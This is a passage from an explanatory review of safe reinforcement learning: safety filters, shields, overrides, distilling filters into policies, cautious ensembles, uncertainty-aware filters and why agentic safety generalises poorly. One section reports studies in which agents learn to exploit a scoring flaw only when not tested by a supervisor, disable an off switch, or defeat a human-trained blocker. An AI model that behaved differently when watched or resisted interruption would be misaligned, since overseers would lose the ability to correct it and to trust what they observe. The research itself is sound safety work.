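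The paper compares two ways of weighting the classifier's mistakes. Focal loss concentrates on examples that the classifier finds hard. The KL-balanced version also gives more weight to mistakes that would change what the policy does. These are the Craftax returns for the most capable of the three network designs:

| Training | Return with the true mask | Return with the predicted mask |
|---|---|---|
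| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and classifier, focal loss | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and classifier, KL-balanced | 48.8 | 43.2 |
| No mask at any time | 43.9 | 43.9 |

The test in which the score fell from 45.6 to −0.9 replaced the original mask with one from the agent's own predictor, but according to an appendix, the mask-only agent had no trained predictor. A meaningless mask can block the right actions and allow the wrong ones, so it could ruin a good policy too. The fall therefore does not prove that a masked agent is helpless alone, although the main text of the paper presents it as proof. The probability of 0.3 to 0.5 for "descend" in the wrong places is better evidence of what the policy itself had learned.

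The return of 43.2 shows that a trained predictor can replace the true mask with little loss of return. Training with the mask did not improve the predictor, though. An agent trained with a classifier but no mask did equally well when it used predicted masks.

The classifier also learned from a correct label for every action in every training state, because the researchers had written the game's rules into a program. Zabounidis and colleagues expect it to perform worse with incomplete or noisy labels. If trained on partial labels, it could miss hazards and forbid safe actions, as other constraint models do. The KL-balanced weighting adds to the risk because it gives little weight to mistakes about unsafe actions that the policy currently ignores but may later favour.

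### What different algorithms learn from an override

When a safety filter is in place, the action an agent proposes can differ from the one that happens. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, represent this with a modified-action Markov decision process, which adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary Markov decision process, this probability is π(a | s). With a filter, it is zero for every action the filter blocks. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it can also represent a supervisor who tests the agent elsewhere before deciding whether to step in.

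Learning algorithms that give the same result in an ordinary decision process can give different results here. Q-learning and the related algorithm Sarsa both update the value of an action by adding the reward to the discounted value of the next state. They differ in which action they use to value that next state:

- Q-learning uses the best action there, even if the filter would block it.
- "Virtual" Sarsa uses the action that the agent's own policy would choose.
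- "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that actually happens, after any override.

Langlois and Everitt prove that the first two ignore overrides and converge to the policy that would be best without a filter. Empirical Sarsa, when it converges, accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the present action. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a whole policy and keep those that get the most reward, adapt fully to the overrides.

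In one test, the agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. It can complete the task honestly, for a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the scoring for one point more. When it chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. The environment reverses the agent's choice 10% of the time. The average rewards below follow from these rules.

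| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent would average 1.8. In all 100 training runs, each algorithm learned the behaviour shown in the table. In a second test, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not disable an off switch, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable it so that nobody could interrupt them.

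An algorithm that ignores overrides has no incentive to get round the filter, but its policy still favours the prohibited action. An algorithm that responds to overrides may learn to avoid states where the filter acts, which usefully extends the prohibition. It may also learn to defeat the filter, as the Road Runner agents did with their human-trained blocker.

The convergence proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. A filter that always blocks an action in some state violates this condition. The action's estimated value there then depends on its initial value and on how updates from other states change the shared parameters.

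What the agent learns also depends on which action the software records. Suppose a robot in cell 2 of the icy corridor proposes "forward" and the filter makes it go back to cell 1. If the software records "forward", the agent learns that going forward from cell 2 leads harmlessly to cell 1. If it records "back", the agent learns nothing about going forward. Neither record includes the slide off the edge, so the agent can learn to avoid "forward" only if the team adds another signal, such as a penalty for being overridden.

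### Switching the filter off

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a two-player version of Snake. Before each decision, the shield calculated how likely each action was to break the safety rule within the next few steps, and blocked those that were too risky. The shield improved performance during learning in every case. In most experiments, though, agents trained with it learned less safe policies than agents that trained without a shield and learned from their own crashes.

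This happened even when the agent received a negative reward for each action the shield blocked. Könighofer and colleagues concluded that an agent trained with a shield still needs it after training.

The size of the penalty may matter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight with a filter that changed each unsafe command as little as possible. They subtracted α times the squared size of the change from the reward, so larger corrections drew larger penalties. A perfect flight would score 250.

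| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a small penalty, the drone could hardly fly without the filter. When α was 10 or more, the average return was the same with and without the filter, though at α = 10 the results without it varied a lot.

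Without the filter, all of the drones still broke the constraints, although larger penalties led to fewer violations. The figure of eight extended slightly beyond the space where the drone was allowed to fly, so following it closely earned reward but violated the constraints. A team that compared only the returns for α = 10 would have wrongly concluded that the policy had learned the filter's constraints. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise keeping the filter on.

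### Copying the filter into the policy

A team may have good reason to remove a filter when several robots share a space, because one filter has to process all their positions and commands at once. In the simulations in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026), the filter took 17 milliseconds per step for 20 robots, a third of the time available. A trained policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot, and the robots didn't need to communicate with each other.

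Gadipudi and colleagues identify two ways a safety filter limits what the agent learns. First, the agent does not see the consequences of unsafe actions. The filter can turn many different proposals into the same action, with the same outcome, so an algorithm that learns values for proposals can rate a dangerous one as highly as a safe one. They avoid this with implicit Q-learning, which learns only from the actions that were carried out. Second, the filter keeps the robots out of the states just before a collision, so the training data contain few examples of what to do there.

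They address the missing states with distillation, which means training the policy to imitate the filter. At each update, the software generates hypothetical states in which robots are close to an obstacle, a wall or each other and moving towards it. The filter computes a safe action for each state, and the policy is trained to output the same action. No robot has to enter these states. The filter labels them, as a person did in ReQueST.

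The researchers trained policies with three robots and four obstacles, then tested them without the filter. They also tested them with 16 robots and two obstacles. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard algorithm that learns values for the proposed actions.

| Training with the filter | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
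| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% | 13% |
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation | 0% | 7% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 2% |

None of these policies would have had an accident with the filter on, so the training record doesn't show the difference between 98.3% and zero. Learning only from executed actions removes most of the collisions in the familiar setting but doesn't help in a crowd the robots never encountered in training, while distillation helps in both. Each zero comes from 300 episodes, which puts the true rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

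Giving reward more weight in training increased collisions in large teams. With 16 robots, those trained by distillation alone had the fewest collisions but reached only 93% of the goals, compared with nearly 100% when distillation was combined with implicit Q-learning.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that small errors in the imitation do not accumulate. Let h be a robot's distance from its safety margin. The filter allows h to shrink no faster than αh, where α is now a constant that controls how cautiously the robot approaches. If the policy never exceeds this limit by more than ν, the robot never goes more than ν/α past the margin, however long it runs. For example, with α = 2 per second and ν = 0.1 metres per second, it goes at most 5 cm past. Past the margin, h is negative, so the filter requires the robot to move back, and faster the further it has gone. At ν/α past the margin, the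 required speed of retreat is ν, which cancels the largest possible error.

To turn the imitation error into a probability of collision, the proof assumes that, for some constant C, the robots visit no region more than C times as often as distillation samples it. The bound grows in proportion to C, and no such constant exists if the robots enter a region that distillation never samples. The proof also covers only robots whose policy sets their velocity directly. The robots in the table control their acceleration, so the evidence for their safety comes from the tests.

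Distillation worked here because the filter had every obstacle's position and a correct formula for avoiding it, so it could reliably label any invented state. A filter learned from partial labels would also label states where it is wrong, and distillation would copy its missed hazards into the policy.

### Keeping the filter on permanently

An obvious reply to all these tests is that the filter can stay on, in which case it doesn't matter what the policy would do without it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a strong version of this claim. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which replaces every action that could take the agent out of the largest set of states where it can stay safe forever, and leaves every other action unchanged. It also assumes that the agent starts inside that set, rewards are bounded, the world's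 rules don't change, and the same filter stays in place after training.

With the filter, the agent never fails, even during training, and any algorithm that converges in ordinary decision processes still converges. If a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then running that policy through the filter gives a return within ε of the best that any safe policy could achieve.

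The best return an agent can achieve with the filter is the same as the best return of any safe policy without it. The filter doesn't alter safe policies, so they earn the same return either way, and it turns every other policy into a safe one.

The theorem does not require the agent to learn any prohibitions. In the icy corridor, a policy can propose "back" in cell 2, or it can propose "forward" and have the filter override it. Both policies behave identically, so they earn the same return and count as equally good, but only the first is safe without the filter. The theorem is therefore compatible with the tests with filters switched off.

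Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks. They had to learn the filters because exact methods cannot handle so many state variables. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and accepted the action only if the car could come to a stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task. A faster filter, based on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than either of the two methods that trained without a filter. Both filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones.

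Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend the proof to games between two opponents. If both players have perfect filters and keep to safe actions, any equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among all safe strategies, so neither player gains by switching to another safe strategy. In a simulated game between four-legged robots, where a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision, their agents had a higher win rate than agents from eight rival methods. These agents also used learned filters, so the proof does not cover them, but the results support the approach.

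A perfect filter is hard to build from partial labels because it has to classify every action correctly in every state from which the agent can stay safe, including the unlabelled ones. A team that had such a filter would not need to extend the labels. The simulated car's filter came close because it could test each action in an accurate simulator and had a simple way to keep the car safe, by stopping it.

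Even a filter that stays on permanently gives no protection against a hazard it misses, so the agent's own policy determines what happens there. An agent trained behind a filter may have learned nothing that would make it avoid the hazard, and if the unsafe action earns reward, training will make the agent take it more often. There is therefore still a reason to penalise corrections or distil the filter when the filter stays on. Either might give the policy some tendency to avoid hazards that resemble the ones the filter catches, but the experiments described here measured that tendency only with the whole filter switched off, not with a filter that has a few gaps.

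## Acting where the labels give no reliable answer

An agent in a state unlike any labelled one can either apply what it has learned or hold back. Applying it is sometimes right, as Mohammedalamen and Bowling found when they hid the rewards in half of the room where their robot watered plants.

### A room with rewards in one half

The robot can move in four directions, water, or stay put. It earns 1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet plant and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. In this experiment it saw those rewards only in the left half of the room. One neural network learned to predict the rewards from the robot's surroundings and its action. A second network then learned which actions to take, using these predictions as its reward in both halves.

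The robot earned almost as much on the right as on the left. Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute the small difference to the walls, which make some positions on the left look different from those on the right. The reward network did not take the monitor's state as input, so it could not learn that a plant's value depends on being watched.

They then put four plants in each half and added four cacti to the right half. Watering a cactus loses 1, but the robot never saw that penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants. Its inputs did distinguish cacti from plants, because three binary digits encode each cell's contents, with 110 for a plant, 011 for a cactus and 000 for bare floor.

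The network could fit the labels without using that difference. Everything that grew in the left half was an ordinary plant, so "water anything dry that grows" fits the labels as well as "water anything dry with the code 110". The only penalties were for wet plants and bare floor. No label covered a dry plant that should stay dry, and more labels from the left half would not have covered one either.

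A linear model shows how the wrong prediction can arise. Suppose the predicted reward for watering is a constant plus a weight for each digit that equals 1. Bare floor fixes the constant at −0.2. A dry plant earns 1, so the first two weights must add up to 1.2, and the smallest weights that do this are 0.6 each. The third digit is always 0 in the left half, so training leaves its weight near zero. The prediction for a cactus is then −0.2 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.4, and the robot waters it. The real network is not linear, but its labels also gave no information about the third digit.

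### Optimising for the worst k of N models

The remedy that Mohammedalamen and Bowling tried comes from Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*. It trains many reward models on the same labels, each from different random starting weights. Where the labels settle the answer, the models should agree. Elsewhere they may differ, and the method treats their differences as a measure of what the labels leave open. It then improves a policy as follows:

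1. Draw N of the models at random.
2. Calculate the return that the current policy would earn under each.
3. Keep the k models with the lowest returns.
4. Adjust the policy to earn more on average under those k.
5. Repeat with a new draw.

The policy maximises the average if k equals N, but is optimised for unfavourable models if k is much smaller. This approximates conditional value at risk, a standard measure of risk that averages over the worst fraction of cases.

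Suppose the robot is next to a novel plant, and leaving it alone earns 0. Ten models predict these rewards for watering it: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, −0.3, −0.6 and −1.0.

| Setting | Predictions that count | Their average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-of-10 | all ten | 0.22 | water |
| 5-of-10 | 0.4, 0.2, −0.3, −0.6, −1.0 | −0.26 | leave alone |
| 1-of-10 | −1.0 | −1.0 | leave alone |

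For a familiar plant, the ten predictions might all lie between 0.95 and 1.05. The agent then waters it under all three settings, because even the lowest prediction is far above zero.

With more than one plant, the algorithm ranks the models by the return of the whole policy, which can make the policy less cautious. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues tested this with networks trained on handwritten digits. Naming the digit correctly earned 1, and asking for help always earned 0.25. They then showed the agent pictures of clothing. A policy based on a single network asked for help less than 2% of the time. A 1-of-20 policy asked for help 89% of the time when the algorithm optimised for each picture separately, but only 29% of the time when it optimised one policy for all 10,000 pictures. The model that gives the lowest return over 10,000 pictures often predicts a fairly high return for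 any particular one. Similarly, a policy optimised over thousands of ordinary states could fail to be cautious about a rare hazard among them.

The method works without a list of safe actions. In a driving test from the same paper, obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but later appeared on the road. Ordinary policies nearly always drove at full speed. The more cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some of the models predicted that the penalty for hitting an obstacle in a ditch would also apply on the road.

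### New plants in a botanical garden

Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested the method in a botanical garden with four plants and four cacti in each half, so the robot could now see the penalty for watering a cactus. The right half also contained four novel plants, whose codes never occurred on the left. They trained 500 reward models, which took about ten minutes each. The table gives the average number of waterings per episode over 30 runs.

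| Plant | One reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, left half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, right half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Novel, code 100 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Novel, code 111 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Novel, code 010 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Novel, codes 001 and 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one reward model, the robot watered the novel plant 100 about as often as the ordinary plants. The 95% interval for that figure is 0.81 to 8.02, so the results must have varied widely between runs. The 5-of-10 and 1-of-10 policies cut the figure to about a fifth while still watering ordinary plants.

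The 10-of-10 policy, which averages the models without pessimism, already achieves most of that cut, from 4.01 to 1.23. It also uses a different learning algorithm from the single-model policy and waters ordinary plants more often, so the algorithm may account for part of the difference. Pessimism alone accounts for the change from 10-of-10 to 1-of-10, which reduced watering of the novel plant by 39% and of the ordinary plants in the right half by 12%.

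Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the robot watered plant 100 because it looks like a "super-plant", with a code exactly opposite to a cactus's. The linear model supports this. It must now also predict −1 for a cactus, and the smallest weights that fit are about 1.07, 0.13 and −0.93. Its predictions for the novel plants are 0.87 for code 100, 0.07 for 111, −0.07 for 010 and 101, and −1.13 for 001. Of these plants, the robot gave more than a negligible amount of water only to 100 and 111, the two with positive predictions.

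Nobody told the robot whether the novel plants need water, so these figures measure how cautious it was, not whether it acted correctly. The robot loses nothing by leaving a plant alone, so holding back is an easy choice. If the novel plants did need water, the robot would be following a needless prohibition by not watering them.

### Treating an uncertain prediction as a failure

A robot can also be unsure what its actions will do. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* adds this kind of doubt to a latent safety filter, which works backwards from failures using a learned world model. The new filter, UNISafe, counts a highly uncertain prediction as a failure in its own right:

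1. Five or ten small networks each predict the next latent state, as an average with a spread around it.
2. The uncertainty u is the entropy (a measure of spread) of all the predictions pooled together, minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, u is zero, because they agree about how noisy the outcome is. If each predicts a narrow range in a different place, u is large.
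3. Conformal calibration sets a threshold ε from recorded runs kept out of training, so that u rarely exceeds ε on familiar steps.
4. The failure label ℓ(z) becomes min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}, where κ is a positive constant. This is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u is above ε.
5. The safety Bellman equation carries these negative values back to earlier states, so the robot can turn away before it reaches a state it cannot predict.

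The calibration limits only false alarms. It uses familiar steps because nobody has labelled unfamiliar ones, so it cannot guarantee that u will exceed ε on a dangerous step.

The researchers tested when this helps by training filters for a simulated car. The training data combined 1,000 expert runs that avoided an obstacle with a varying number of random runs, some of which hit it. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe states, so guessing scores 50%.

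| Random runs added | Ordinary latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 79% | 93% |
| 100 | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |

UNISafe does much better when the recordings contain few failures or none, and its advantage disappears once they cover the hazard well.

UNISafe's error rates depend heavily on the threshold, ε. In another test, the car had never entered the failure region during training. With the calibrated threshold, UNISafe classified 5% of unsafe states as safe and 7% of safe states as unsafe. Raising ε by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states classified as safe to 56%, while lowering it by 0.3 increased the share of safe states classified as unsafe to 15%.

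The researchers also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm that pulls blocks from a Jenga tower. A tower can collapse in many ways, but the training data contained only 90 failures. The researchers replayed the commands from 50 runs that had brought the tower down. The tower fell again in 41 of the replays with an ordinary latent filter and in 4 with UNISafe.

In a simulated task where an arm had to pull out the middle block of three, more cautious filters failed less often but left more runs unfinished. With the ordinary filter, 30% of runs failed and 1% were unfinished. With UNISafe, 20% failed and 8% were unfinished. With a version that did not separate disagreement from ordinary noise, 18% failed and 28% were unfinished, because it also avoided actions whose outcomes were only variable.

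Treating uncertainty as a failure also worked better than penalizing it. A policy trained for the same task with half of u subtracted from its reward failed in 63% of runs. A large enough reward can outweigh such a penalty, leading the agent to go ahead despite the uncertainty. Adding UNISafe to that policy reduced failures to 26%, though a third of the runs then ended unfinished.

The fallback policy is no help when every available action is uncertain. The researchers therefore added a rule that the robot must stop and ask for a person if u exceeds ε even for the fallback action. In the Jenga task, a target block of a different colour did not trigger this rule, but a much larger change to the scene did.

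*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) argues that UNISafe can keep a robot out of unseen regions that are safe. The paper's alternative adapts the filter during operation and bounds the long-run average error rate. This bound is useful when a robot can recover from its errors, but it protects less well against a single irreparable error, which can happen even when the average error rate is low.

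### When all the models agree and are wrong

Both worst-k-of-N policies and UNISafe depend on disagreement, but models trained on the same labels can all make the same mistake. To check this in the cactus room, suppose 500 linear models of the kind described above start with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1. Training on the left half moves the first two weights until they add up to 1.2. The first two digits are always equal there, so training preserves the initial difference between these two weights. It never changes the third weight.

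All 500 models then predict a reward between 0.2 and 0.6 for watering a cactus. Even the lowest prediction is above zero, so a 1-of-10 policy waters it.

If the starting weights instead ranged from −1 to 1, the predictions could fall between −1.6 and 2.4, and the same policy would usually leave the cactus dry. Watering the cactus is equally harmful in both cases. In this example, how much the models disagree depends on how the designer initialised them.

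Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested their cautious policies only in the botanical garden, where the labels already included a plant that the robot must not water. Their results show that caution can limit how far a known reward spreads to new plants, but not that it would have saved the cacti in the original room, where no label had shown that kind of hazard.

The models' predictions must also agree on what is safe. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained their digit models on 1% of the images, with a little noise in the rewards, making the policy more pessimistic did not make it more cautious. The models had too little data to learn that asking for help always earns a small reward, so asking did not appear safer than guessing. With 10% of the images, the pessimistic policies became even more cautious than with the full set.

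UNISafe's small networks are separate from the world model that the filter plans with, so they may not reflect that model's errors. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that the world model can be wrong on steps that u marks as familiar.

In Cao and Bansal's simulation, a car crashed on a slippery patch while its ensemble still agreed. Their method partly addresses this problem by comparing the world model's predictions with what the robot then observes, and using the error to correct the safety value during operation. This can catch a mistake that all the models share, but only after the robot has experienced a prediction error, which is too late if the first error is fatal. An agent that asks a mentor whenever no labelled state is close enough also doesn't rely on disagreement between models, but it needs a trustworthy measure of distance.

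Disagreement is a good reason to hold back, but agreement is only weak evidence that an action is safe. This is another reason to label some states at random.

### The caution that a representation forces

When a filter can't distinguish safe states from unsafe ones, it has to treat them alike, so a cautious filter also blocks safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, from November 2026, quantifies this effect. It groups recorded actions that are similar and were taken in similar latent states. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose group also contains an unsafe one.

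Suppose a filter makes one decision per group and must accept no unsafe action in the data. It has to refuse every group that contains an unsafe action, including any safe actions in that group. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that the filter can refuse.

The floor of 200 cells is an extreme case. If the robot's camera picks up signs but not moisture, the unlabelled cells form two groups. The group with signs has 20 hazards and 5 safe cells, and the group without signs has 10 hazards and 115 safe cells. Both groups contain hazards, so the overlap is 100%, and a filter that misses no hazards must forbid the whole floor. With a moisture sensor, the groups become 30 wet hazards and 120 dry safe cells, and the overlap is zero.

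In the simulated maze with a movable block, the overlap was 96–97% for the latent states of an ordinary world model, 94–96% when that model was also trained on safety labels, and 44–46% for a separate encoder trained only on the labels. The share of safe actions that the trained filters refused was much smaller than the overlap, because the filters could distinguish cases within a group and did not have to catch every hazard. The overlap also changes with the size of the groups. For the separate encoder, it was 52–54% with half as many clusters of latent states and 37% with twice as many, so it is useful only for comparing representations with the same number of clusters.

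The need for caution makes a poor representation more costly:

| Unsafe actions the team will accept | Safe actions refused, ordinary world model | Safe actions refused, separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 11% | 7% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |

Tightening the threshold cannot give the filter information it lacks. In the 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model refused the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted it in both in the other 116. It therefore made one mistake in every pair, and moving the threshold would only have changed how many of the 600 mistakes were missed hazards rather than safe actions refused.

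Kim and colleagues found the same trade-off between errors in their test with the opaque bottle, where the camera-only model had underestimated the chance of a spill. They calibrated its threshold on 50 recorded spills, aiming to miss about 12% of them. To meet that target, the controller had to switch to its fallback plan whenever the predicted chance of a spill exceeded 2%. The threshold was 24% for a model that also used a touch sensor.

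After calibration, both controllers spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle, close to the target rate. Calibration made the camera-only controller safe enough by making it block most harmless movements. With an empty bottle, which is always safe to tilt, it allowed the movement in 18% of trials, while the controller with touch allowed it in 60%.

A sensor that is available only during training can help a little. For their wax-melting task, Kim and colleagues trained a world model to predict infrared images from colour ones, then ran the robot on colour images alone. The robot lifted the pan off the hotplate in all 20 trials, which it had rarely done with a model trained only on colour images. But the new model still could not infer the wax's temperature. The robot intervened earlier on average than it did using the filter with an infrared camera, and the temperature at which it intervened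 varied much more.

### Making safety critics less cautious

Designers can also make a safety critic cautious by training it to overestimate danger. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains the critic to give higher estimates of danger for actions that the current policy would choose and lower ones for actions in the recorded data. An action missing from the data therefore gets a high estimate until experience lowers it.

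This can go too far. If the critic rates nearly every action as highly dangerous, the estimates hardly differ from each other, and the agent cannot learn which way to adjust its behaviour. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, therefore concentrate the overestimation where the critic is uncertain and expects a high cost. They multiply the usual conservative term by

log(1 + u) × (2 if the predicted cost is above average, otherwise 1)

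where u now measures how sensitive the critic is to the sample in question. A familiar, low-cost action with u = 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.1. An unfamiliar, high-cost one with u = 10 gets 4.8, about 50 times as much.

The table gives average reward, then average cost, for two of their navigation tasks and a robot arm.

| Task | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Adjusted critic |
|---|---|---|---|
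| Reach goals among many hazards | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| Press buttons among fewer hazards | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| Move an arm to a target | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |

The agent with the adjusted critic earned the most reward on all three tasks, but it was not consistently safer. On the button task, its cost was slightly higher than with either of the other critics. Bethell and colleagues report a cut of nearly 40% in cost on that task, but this is relative to an agent with no safety critic.

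A single critic can be overconfident where data are sparse, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) combines several critics and gives most weight to the worst estimates. This applies the worst-k-of-N idea to danger instead of reward, so it too fails if all the critics make the same mistake.

Bethell and colleagues' method also estimates costs for the state-action pairs about which the critic is most uncertain. It interpolates between the nearest pairs that the critic predicts confidently, then trains the critic towards the result. Leaving out this step raised the cost on the goal-reaching task from 5.05 to 5.44. But the step relies on nearby pairs having similar costs. If an unlabelled hazard were surrounded by states that the critic confidently predicted to be safe, the method would assign it a low cost, and the critic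 would become less uncertain about it even though nobody had checked it.

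## Evidence from language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model does a task by calling tools, such as a file manager or a web browser, and reading what they return. Its state is the conversation so far, including the user's request and every tool result, and its action is the next message or tool call. Two long conversations are rarely identical, so almost every state the agent reaches is unlabelled. Safety training covers a few dozen to a few thousand sample tasks, and the developer hopes that the model will behave as safely on other tasks.

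Hazards for a language-model agent also depend on the task. A wet cell is dangerous wherever the robot is going, but deleting a file can be right in one task and disastrous in another. The agent has to work out what would be unsafe from the request and from what it has read during the task.

### A theorem about tasks and controllers

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that safe behaviour is inherently harder to generalize to new tasks than the ability to perform them. An agent that receives its task at run time has to learn a map from tasks to behaviours. If a small change in the task can require a large change in behaviour, examples from some tasks are a poor guide to behaviour on similar ones. The map's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in behaviour per unit of change in the task, measures this sensitivity.

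Their theorem concerns a system whose state x and action u are lists of numbers:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + D wₜ

A, B and D are fixed matrices and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. At each step the agent loses xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q defines the task by setting the penalty for each kind of deviation from zero, and R sets the penalty for acting. For each Q, the ordinary rule and the safe rule both have the form u = Kx. The ordinary rule, K_unsafe(Q), maximises expected reward under random disturbances. The safe rule, K_safe(Q), maximises reward under the worst disturbances whose total size stays within a limit. Safety here means robustness to disturbances, so the theorem doesn't cover forbidden states.

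If A is small enough and the matrices are symmetric and commute, then (apart from a minor technical condition)

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(K_unsafe)

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the directions in which A and B stretch vectors most line up with the direction in which control is penalized least. In one of their experiments, ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and α = 0.9, so the factor is 0.243/‖A‖. At ‖A‖ = 0.05, the safe map must be at least about 4.9 times as steep as the ordinary one. At ‖A‖ = 0.3, the factor is 0.81, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe map is steeper. In their numerical estimates on random systems, the safe map was consistently steeper, even where the theorem's conditions failed.

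A one-dimensional case shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the next state is 0.1x + 0.5u + w and the loss at each step is qx² + u², so the task is the single number q. Solving both problems gives these rules:

| Task, q | Ordinary rule | Safe rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | u = −0.005x | u = −0.056x |
| 0.2 | u = −0.010x | u = −0.111x |
| 0.4 | u = −0.018x | u = −0.200x |
| 0.8 | u = −0.034x | u = −0.200x |

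Nine tenths of any deviation disappears on its own by the next step, so the ordinary rule hardly acts, whatever the task. The safe rule guards against a persistent push in one direction, and the strength of its response depends on q. Between the first two rows, the safe rule changes about 12 times as much as the ordinary rule.

Much of that is a matter of scale. Doubling q from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the value each rule gives, so the two rules would be about equally easy to learn if we measured errors as a percentage of the right answer. The bend at q = 0.36, where the safe rule suddenly stops changing, might make that rule harder to learn, and a system with many dimensions could have many such bends. The theorem covers only steepness. Slutzky and colleagues rely on earlier results to connect steepness with difficulty of learning, and they list this as a limitation.

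### Copying a safe teacher and an unsafe one

To test the idea, Slutzky and colleagues trained students to imitate either a teacher that follows safety requirements or one that ignores them. For the linear systems and the quadcopter, the table gives the squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs as a percentage of the squared size of the teacher's output. For customer records, it gives the percentage of the student's actions that differ from the teacher's.

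| Setting | Teacher | Error on trained tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, learning the rules K | Safe | 0.01% | 12.7% |
| Linear system, learning the rules K | Unsafe | 0.13% | 0.14% |
| Linear system, learning from actions | Safe | 0.02% | 40.2% |
| Linear system, learning from actions | Unsafe | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden cubes | 0.006% | 1.4% |
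| Quadcopter | Safe, resists gusts | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.003% | 0.25% |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |

On trained tasks, the students copied both kinds of teacher about equally well. On new tasks, the safe teacher's student always did worse. Its error was about 100 times as large as the other student's in the linear systems, 6 to 8 times as large with the quadcopter, and 1.5 times as large with the language model.

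Scale can't explain the linear result, because these errors are relative to the right answer. Numerical noise might explain some of it. The software finds each safe rule by searching for the smallest disturbance limit it can solve for, and a network can memorise any noise from that search on trained tasks but can't predict it on new ones.

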